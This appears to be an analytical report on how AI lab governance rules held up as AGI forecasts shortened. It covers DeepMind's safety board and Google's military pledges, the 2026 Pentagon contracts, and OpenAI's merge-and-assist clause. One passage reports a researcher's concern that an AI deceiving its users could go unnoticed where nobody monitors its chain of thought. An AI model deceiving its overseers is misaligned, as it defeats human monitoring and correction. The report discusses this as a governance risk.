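# How AI lab governance built for long timelines holds up when progress speeds up

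## What early AI companies expected, and the rules they wrote

AI lab governance is the rules that companies developing advanced artificial intelligence place on themselves, including charters, oversight boards, limits on investors' profits, contract terms and safety policies. Three companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote the best-known examples between 2014 and 2023. Many of those rules concern a technology that did not yet exist. When asked, researchers in the field tended to expect it around the middle of the century or later.

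That technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people at most work. Definitions vary, and a stricter one makes the expected date later. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A *timeline* is a forecast of how long it will take to reach AGI or some other stated capability. *Forecast error* is the gap between when people expected a capability and when it arrived.

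Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching investors a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quotes Hassabis defending the sale partly by saying that senior people at Google liked the idea of DeepMind's ethics committee.

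OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) listed donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had together committed $1 billion, and promised research free of any need to earn a financial return. The organization has since become largely commercial. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, puts the nonprofit foundation's remaining stake in the business at 26 percent.

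Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, but largely decide for themselves how much weight to give each. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has committed to reporting on its progress every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is one of these reports.

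### Forecasts at the time of writing

In the survey closest in time to DeepMind's sale, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The phrase meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI as defined above.

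*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed a better-defined group and used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which would be achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they thought the event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

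The same averaged curve reached 10 percent in 2025, nine years after the survey. A company that accepted the survey's estimates when it wrote a charter in 2018 therefore had grounds to plan for several decades, but also to prepare for a one in ten chance that it would need to be ready within seven years.

The date hardly moved over the next six years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019. They used a slightly looser definition, which required only "almost every task", and got an even chance by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 shifted their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. AI Impacts, a research group that had worked on the 2016 survey, reran it between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738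 people responded, 17 percent of those contacted, and the even-chance date was 2059. A later paper gives the date as 2060.

The drop came a year later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. They kept the 2022 definition, asking respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The even-chance date fell to 2047 and the 10 percent date to 2027. The wider pool of respondents does not seem to explain the drop, since researchers from the four added venues answered much like those from the original two.

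The survey results give good reasons to doubt these dates. Some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. In all three surveys they were more than sixty years apart, with the even-chance date for full automation falling in 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. The form of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Answers also varied by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected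 machines to do every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

These answers are so sensitive to wording that they are poor evidence about when AGI will come, but they are decent evidence of what someone drafting a rule in 2018 or early 2023 would have found if they had looked up the field's opinion.

The founders did not all share that opinion. Bell reports that Hassabis told a London audience in November 2015 that human-level general AI was "many decades away", and that debate about it should start at once. In December 2016 Suleyman put it at least a couple of decades off, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), whose headline mistakenly gives him Hassabis's job. Their co-founder Legg expected it sooner. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of existing by 2028, an estimate he has told TIME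 he first made more than two decades ago. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he has kept the 2028 date for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years later. By May 2023 Hassabis had come much closer to Legg's view, saying that AI with human-level intelligence could be "just a few years" away, as quoted in Bove's *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023).

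OpenAI declined to predict when AGI would arrive. Its founders wrote in 2015 that AI's surprising history made human-level AI hard to predict, and its 2018 Charter describes the timeline as uncertain. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, found that employees nonetheless voted on the date every year. Their estimates differed widely, but half the employees bet that AGI would arrive within 15 years, or by about 2035.

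Before publishing any of the company's rules examined below, Anthropic's leaders said they expected major advances in AI soon. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March, says the company was founded partly because of a belief that AI could have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, "perhaps in the coming decade". In a summary posted to a discussion forum, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that simple extrapolation suggested AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within ten years, though progress might also slow or halt.

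"Long timelines" fairly describes the field up to 2022 and DeepMind's public statements around the time of its sale. It describes OpenAI only loosely and Anthropic hardly at all. If an Anthropic rule later failed, the reason cannot have been a belief that AGI was half a century away.

### How large the error is

Nobody can yet calculate the forecast error for AGI, because people do not agree that it has arrived. We can only compare old forecasts with new ones, and the new ones differ widely from each other.

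*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts at the slow end of the range. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065. The superforecasters' median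 year was 2047.

The 2050 date applies only to futures in which the panel comes to agree before 2100. Including the other 20 percent of futures moves the overall even-chance date to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. By those numbers, the 2061 date that researchers gave in 2016 was not badly wrong, though they were answering about a different milestone, so the comparison is rough.

Anthropic's staff are among those who expect the fastest progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of them expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the surveys polled 1,334 employees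 and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. If the staff are right about their own jobs, and if those jobs are any guide to other work, the forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were wrong by around three decades.

There are reasons both to doubt and to trust forecasts from people who work at AI companies. They chose to work there, have a stake in the company's success, and do the kind of work AI has learned fastest, but they also see more of the newest systems than almost anyone else. They and the expert panel could both be right, since a Nobel-level discovery takes brilliance in one area, while the panel's standard takes competence across every desk job in the economy. But different milestones cannot explain the whole gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel,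 concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also found wide disagreement among the experts, which accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

One short-range forecast has already been tested. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. When the 2026 survey opened, the best system managed tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the growth expected by December had come in under three weeks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel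 underestimates the pace of progress, at least on software, but it is weak evidence about 2050. Forecasters who follow the subject closely have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### How a forecast gets into a rule

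Hardly any of the companies' rules contain a date for AGI, but an expectation about timing can still shape a rule in three ways.

The most visible sign of long timelines in these rules is a trigger that the drafters expect to be far off. A *trigger* is a condition that, once met, obliges a company to do something it promised. OpenAI's Charter, for instance, suggests that a typical trigger might be a rival project having a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. A promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears, whatever the date, is called an *if-then commitment*. On paper, forecast errors don't affect it, because it binds in 2027 exactly as it would in 2057. But the forecast does affect how demanding the promise seems. Executives who expect to face the condition in thirty years, when they may have left the company, can agree to a sacrifice that they would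 resist if it were due next spring. Using that willingness while it lasts has some merit, because before anybody knows which company will be ahead, each can accept a rule that the eventual leader would refuse. However, a promise made easily because its trigger seemed distant is fully tested only when the trigger is near.

Drafters also rely on a forecast when they leave details out of a rule. They may commit the company to a safeguard and put off deciding what it is, as OpenAI did in the Charter when it left the specifics of helping a rival to "case-by-case agreements". Postponing is often sensible. Nobody in 2014 could have specified security measures for a kind of system that nobody had designed, and a guess might have been worse than leaving the details out. But postponing assumes that the details will be written before the capability arrives. If the capability arrives first, the company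 must either write the rule while it has a finished product waiting and competitors are about to release theirs, or go ahead without one.

The third way is the schedule. A company that reviews or reports on a policy every year relies on a year's change being small enough to catch up with afterwards. It relies on this even if nobody who set the schedule was thinking about AI timelines, which is quite possible, since such schedules come from corporate life, where annual accounts and meetings are normal. A review completed in mid-April 2026 that used METR's figure for the best system would have been wrong by a factor of two before the middle of May.

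These weaknesses need different fixes. Safeguards that were put off need time to be drafted, and slow reviews can be scheduled by capability as well as by date. If acting on a trigger would now hurt the company, someone needs the power to enforce it against the company's wishes.

### Seven arrangements and four outcomes

This report uses four terms to describe what happened to the rules in the table below. A rule was *applied* if somebody used the power or kept the promise as written when the occasion arose. It was *revised* if the company changed the text but some version of the original obligation still binds it. It was *left unused* if it stayed in force but nobody invoked it, either because the condition never arose or because the people who held the power chose not to act. It was *abandoned* if the company withdrew it or rewrote it so much that the original obligation is gone.

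One rule can fit several of these labels over the years. Revised rules are hard to tell from abandoned ones because companies seldom announce that they are dropping a safety promise. They usually present the new text as an improvement, and sometimes it is. A rule counts as revised rather than abandoned if the company would still have to do what it first promised when the trigger is met. A rule that has never been used has not necessarily failed. For example, OpenAI had no occasion to assist a rival close to AGI in years when no rival was close.

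The last column gives the even-chance date from the latest survey carried out before the company adopted the rule, counting only the surveys of 2012/13, 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2012/13 date uses the easier definition.

| First text | Company | Arrangement | What it was for | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind | Ethics and safety board, agreed around the sale to Google | Oversight of how Google used DeepMind's technology | 2040–2050 |
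| 2018 | OpenAI | Merge-and-assist clause in the Charter | Ending a race by helping a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI first | 2061 |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Profit cap, under nonprofit control | Limiting investors' earnings, with any excess going to the nonprofit | 2061 |
| 2019 | OpenAI and Microsoft | AGI clause in their contracts | Changing Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI | 2061 |
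| 2023 (September) | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities as models improve | 2060 |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Letting people with no financial stake elect some of the directors | 2060 |
| 2023 (December) | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Measuring dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards they require | 2047 |

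## DeepMind's safety board and its failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders set two conditions when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Google had to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology, and had to keep that technology out of military and surveillance work. Neither company has published the sale agreement, so outsiders cannot check the wording of the conditions, whether they legally bound Google, or whether a later reorganization released Google from them.

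There is still good evidence that the conditions existed. Hassabis spoke publicly about the ethics committee in 2015, and TIME later described the ban on military and surveillance use as a major promise that DeepMind's leaders won from Google. When an interviewer told Hassabis that he had signed a contract containing this ban, he defended Google's later actions and did not dispute the contract. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from the company in 2026, quotes the exchange in his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which is one of the main sources for the later part of this story.

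Much of this account of the years between 2014 and 2021 relies on *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and on accounts from Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis, and from rivals at OpenAI. These sources were recalling private negotiations years later, and Hassabis in particular has reason to remember his attempts at independence as serious and his later acceptance of Google's control as wise. The book is most reliable where it agrees with what reporters found at the time.

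### A board that met once

Google and DeepMind never published a list of the board's members. According to Mallaby, Elon Musk hosted its first meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, his rocket company. TIME reports that the board met only once and that Google's AI Principles, a company-wide ethics policy, replaced it.

The choice of members probably contributed to the board's failure. Four months after the meeting, Musk and others announced OpenAI, so someone DeepMind had invited to oversee its work was now funding a competitor. This problem is hard to avoid, because the people who know enough about advanced AI to oversee a company, and care enough to give up their time for it, are also the people most likely to start or fund another one. But the conflict of interest explains only why this particular group could not continue, not why Google didn't appoint other people.

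Long timelines help explain why nobody insisted that Google use the board. The founders had wanted it for decisions about a technology that Hassabis still thought was decades away, and DeepMind was then best known for programs that played Atari games. A board with nothing to decide can stop meeting without visible consequences. No known term of the sale specified how often the board had to meet, who could convene it, or what Google had to do if it objected. Google left the board unused and then abandoned it within a few years of the sale.

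### Project Mario

The founders then spent several years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, under a plan code-named Project Mario. According to Mallaby, a board of nine would have governed DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents.

The split matters because this board would have controlled any AGI that DeepMind built. If it decided by simple majority, any decision would have needed five votes. When the founders and Alphabet disagreed, each side would have had three votes and needed two of the three independents. People who worked for neither company would therefore have decided disputes about whether to release an AGI or whom to sell it to. That was the founders' purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had considered a legal form used by nonprofits because they thought no single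 corporation should control AI that powerful. Alphabet, which already owned DeepMind outright, would have gone from full control to a third of the votes while presumably still paying most of the bills.

The founders also had a fallback plan, reportedly worth $1 billion, in case Google said no, but their threat to leave was weaker than that sum suggests. OpenAI's donors had committed the same amount in 2015, and OpenAI signed its first contract with Microsoft within four years, which suggests that the money would not have lasted long. Google also owned DeepMind's code and computers, so founders who left could have taken their knowledge and perhaps their colleagues, but not the technology they wanted to protect.

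Google's leaders refused. Their refusal is much better documented than their reasons, but the commercial motive is easy to see. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) described a parent company that had covered DeepMind's large losses for years and badly wanted to earn something from its researchers. Such a company has little reason to hand the most valuable possible result of the research to a board it does not control. Every DeepMind breakthrough made AGI seem more plausible, which strengthened the founders' argument for independent control but also meant Google would give up more by agreeing to it.

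The talks ended in the spring of 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the attempt was over and that a review body staffed mostly by senior Google executives would examine DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. Executives can stop a project that worries them, but the founders had worried about cases where Google's commercial interest conflicted with the public's, and a panel of Google executives is poorly placed to handle those.

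Both setbacks came before the rapid progress of the 2020s. The safety board had lapsed by 2018, and the bid for independence failed about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers surveyed in that period still gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2060. Nobody at Google had to choose between keeping a promise and winning a race to AGI. Ownership and money are enough to explain both setbacks. A later section considers whether the same holds at other companies.

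### What Hassabis concluded

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that would keep AGI safe even if the people running Google could not be trusted. He came to think this was nearly impossible. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He thought a safety charter would fail because people who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. So he put his effort into earning the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be in the room when a safety question came up.

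DeepMind's history supports the objection to early rules. The founders worried about who would control an AGI, but the dispute that eventually divided DeepMind's staff was about military use of chatbots and image analysis. Still, if nobody can specify a rule in advance, that is a reason to give someone the power to decide later. Project Mario would have given that power to a board, which would not have needed bright lines to use it.

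Turner replies instead that a person with a seat at the table faces the same crunch as a board member, with less transparency and worse incentives, since that person holds shares in the company and has friends among its executives. He also points out that Hassabis decided that trust was the better approach only after Google refused him a structure that required less of it. Hassabis's view is therefore partly an account of the only option left to him, though this doesn't show that he is wrong, because people often learn from defeat.

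The value of that option depended on DeepMind's standing inside Google, which soon began to change. In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, fearing for its search business. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact, and would include it in corporate costs instead. Fortune (2023) reported this change in April, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, whose research was to power Google's next generation of products. He now held a far more important position, but the organization he led was much less separate from its owner.

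### The pledge on military use

The promise about military use outlasted the board, in altered form. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google responded by publishing its AI Principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

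The new principles were public and applied to all of Google, which made them stronger than a clause in an unpublished sale agreement, but they were also narrower. The reported 2014 promise excluded all military use, whereas the principles allowed Google to sell AI to armed forces for any purpose other than weapons and abusive surveillance. TIME noted that Google could also go ahead with a technology that might cause harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

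Within those limits, the principles had some effect. Turner credits them with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. That year DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Google's Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

Someone also has to check projects against a list of forbidden uses. At Google, a team of about 30 under Jen Gennai had done this. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the company left a tenth of the staff in place and moved the rest to trust and safety, a group in the global affairs division that fights abuse of Google's services. Some of the people who spoke about the change did not know how reviews would work afterward. A Google spokesperson declined to explain this but called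 the change a sign of the company's commitment to responsible AI.

By 2024 some DeepMind employees believed that Google had broken the 2014 promise through its cloud business, which sells computing and AI to governments. TIME reported that nearly 200 of them signed a letter that May asking the company to end military access to DeepMind's technology and create a new body to prevent such use. Three months later, people with knowledge of the matter said they had received no meaningful response. The merger had made the promise very hard to keep. While DeepMind was a separate laboratory, Google could in principle withhold its inventions from militaries. Once DeepMind was building Gemini, which Google sold to all kinds of customers as its main AI product, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would have had to cover Gemini too.

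Google removed the two prohibitions in February 2025. *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (Nusca, 2025) reported the change as the end of a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new text. Asked later whether he had compromised, he said that the world had become more dangerous, that people could no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that companies like Google needed to work with governments. He also said that the principles had not changed, because their basis had always been to weigh benefits against harms.

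Hassabis is right that the 2018 text allowed such weighing, but it also listed things Google would not do whatever the balance, and the revision removed that list. Turner argues that Google cannot break a promise to weigh each case on its merits, so the promise gives outsiders nothing to rely on. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, which rule out some uses, but Google has abandoned its 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons.

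### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. A January 9 memo gave contractors 180 days to agree. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Google was negotiating at the same time and could see what might happen if it refused.

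Google signed the deal in April. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that it lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Google has not published its contract, but press reports quoted by Turner describe several terms. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google must help adjust the system's safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

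Turner reads "should not" as a wish with no binding force. The rest of the contract supports this reading, because a company that cannot veto a use has no obvious way to enforce a limit on it. Enforcement is even harder on classified networks, where Google's staff would not normally see what the military asks the model to do. Turner also worries that deception by the AI itself could go unnoticed. Developers look for signs of it partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and he doubts that a secure military data center would have people trained to do this.

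Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. About 250 employees signed his petition to Dean, then Google's chief scientist, asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any agreement that crossed the red lines on weapons and surveillance. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, which he calls the Framework. Its contract language would require humans to keep appropriate control over each use of force and would bar the AI from turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not under investigation. Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior staff would advise on defense contracts. It could delay a contract by up to ten days, and management could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI employees would disclose each time management did so.

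The proposal was for far less than the founders had asked for in Project Mario. The body could not have blocked anything, and Google's cloud division would have held two of its seats. Over lunch in March, Turner suggested to Dean that he lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. News of the signed contract came less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis, and by Turner's account the two policy staff never evaluated the proposal.

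Turner resigned in June. His essay has the limits of any first-person account by someone who lost an argument. He mostly describes private conversations without quoting them, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions. He infers from the contract's weakness that Dean never threatened to leave. Accounts also differ on the employees' open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Turner says that he and more than 600 others signed it before the deal became public, while Nolan reports more than 580 signatures and dates the letter after the deal became public. But the Framework is public, and Turner's description of the contract's scope matches Nolan's.

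Google's management, as quoted by Turner, defended giving access to its commercial models through an application programming interface (API), with "industry-standard practices and terms", as a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the provider can ordinarily monitor those requests. Turner guesses that the classified version runs on machines inside the government's own network, where Google could monitor nothing. The terms were industry-standard in the sense that most of Google's competitors had accepted similar contracts. This also shows that a company's own pledge does little to restrain it once rivals agree to do without one.

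The older commitments still had some effect. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. In March some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after protests in 2018 and might do so again, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Staff at DeepMind's London office tried to regain some of that influence in May by starting a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. A spokesperson told Nolan that Google would continue to negotiate in good faith.

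### The changes of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to the messages that he and Pichai sent to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), the change would give him time to work on the larger questions about AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with Hassabis advising him. In his message, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

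A chair's power can vary widely, and the messages mention no authority for Hassabis over whether DeepMind releases a model. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory lost some of its independence by losing its chief executive without getting a new one. One of them called it a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Mallaby thought the announcement confirmed what was already true. In remarks reported in Chinese in 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, he said that Kavukcuoglu had been running the research for some time while Hassabis acted as a statesman for AI. Hassabis had given up on outside control of his own laboratory, but in July, according to the same article, he proposed a US-led body, modeled on one in finance, through which the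 AI industry would regulate itself.

The leadership change came amid delayed models, departing researchers and growing pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June release date and was still unreleased. Google did not connect the change to the delays, but Pichai called for the company to accelerate in his message, and Kavukcuoglu told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. After the structures failed, Hassabis had relied on his personal position inside Google to protect safety. That protection could last only as long as he held the position, and he handed over daily control when, by his own estimate, AGI was near.

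Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect their users. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, names the reporter as Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

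Some staff being moved out of DeepMind feared losing their independence and their access to the developers building Gemini, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. They said that without that access they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. In response to the concerns, Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its products. Google had also cited closeness for a move in the opposite direction in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Either arrangement can work if testers see new models early and somebody has to act on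 what they find, but Google has not published terms that guarantee this.

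## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival

DeepMind's founders worried about who would control an AGI they built themselves. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, also addressed the possibility that someone else would build it first. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. People call this the merge-and-assist clause or the stop-and-assist commitment, although the text doesn't mention a merger.

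Developers in a close race have a reason to skimp on testing, because whoever pauses to test may lose. If one of them drops out and helps the leader, the leader has more time to test. The promise also fits OpenAI's stated mission, which, under the Charter, is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff against the company's restructuring. But the Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, so the decision to concede the race would fall to people who have spent years trying to win it.

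The clause is an if-then commitment that does not assume AGI is far away, since the Charter treats the timeline as uncertain. It would have applied in 2019 if a suitable rival had been close to building AGI.

### What the terms require

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge it, so presumably OpenAI would decide. The closest guidance is a passage about using AGI for everyone's benefit and not concentrating power unduly. In 2018 the most obvious candidate to build AGI first was Google's DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with it. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an account in which Altman won Musk's backing for OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to develop AI. Today Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but the two companies also disagree about values. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed its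 own deal on February 28, 2026 (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Each company could cite the other's choice as evidence of poor values.

"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe", since a project can take the risks seriously without knowing how to control them. If the leading rival doesn't meet even this standard, the promise doesn't apply, so OpenAI can keep competing and might feel obliged to speed up. The clause therefore covers races between responsible developers, which are probably not the most dangerous races.

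The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" has two plausible readings. The first requires the rival to get close while OpenAI is still well behind. A neck-and-neck race would then never trigger the clause, although that kind of race leaves the least time for safety. The second requires only that the rival look likely to finish first, perhaps by a month. OpenAI would then have to stop competing when it was itself on the verge of AGI, because it expected to lose narrowly.

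The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Such an agreement would have to settle whether OpenAI stops training new models or also stops selling the ones it has, and whether it contributes staff, computing power or research. The rival could decline the help, and competition authorities might object to a deal in which one leading company agrees not to compete with another.

These details mattered less in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab with little business to give up. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Investors and employees with shares would now lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing.

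Even the Charter's trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", is only an example of what a typical condition "might be". OpenAI could act before a rival reached those odds, or argue that a particular case was not typical.

### The trigger in numbers

If a rival project has the same chance, *p*, of building AGI each year until it succeeds, its chance of not succeeding within two years is (1 − *p*)². The trigger, an even chance of success within two years, requires (1 − *p*)² = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − √0.5, or just over 29 percent a year. The 2016 survey's 10 percent chance within nine years is equivalent to about 1.2 percent a year. A drafter who accepted that figure would have expected the rival's annual chance to rise about 25-fold before the promise took effect.

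If a rival that has just met the condition has a 29 percent chance of building AGI each year, there is a one in four chance that it still won't have built it after four years, and a one in eight chance after six. OpenAI might therefore give up its business for a project that takes far longer than expected. AGI could also arrive before OpenAI has worked out how to help. If the two companies took six months to negotiate an agreement, the rival would have a 16 percent chance of building AGI before they reached one, rising to 29 percent if they took a year. This is a strong reason to draft the main terms in advance, which the Charter does not require.

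The same arithmetic can turn other forecasts into a chance of AGI within two years:

| Who made the forecast | What counts as AGI | Forecast | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% within nine years | About 2% |
| OpenAI employees, around 2020 | AGI as each employee understood it | Half bet on 15 years or less | About 9% |
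| Researchers, October 2023 | Same as in 2016 | 10% by 2027 | About 5% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 20% by 2039 | About 3% |
| Shane Legg, at the end of 2026 | An agent handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | About 50% |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | An internal OpenAI system that he would call AGI | Expected by the end of the year | Above 50% |

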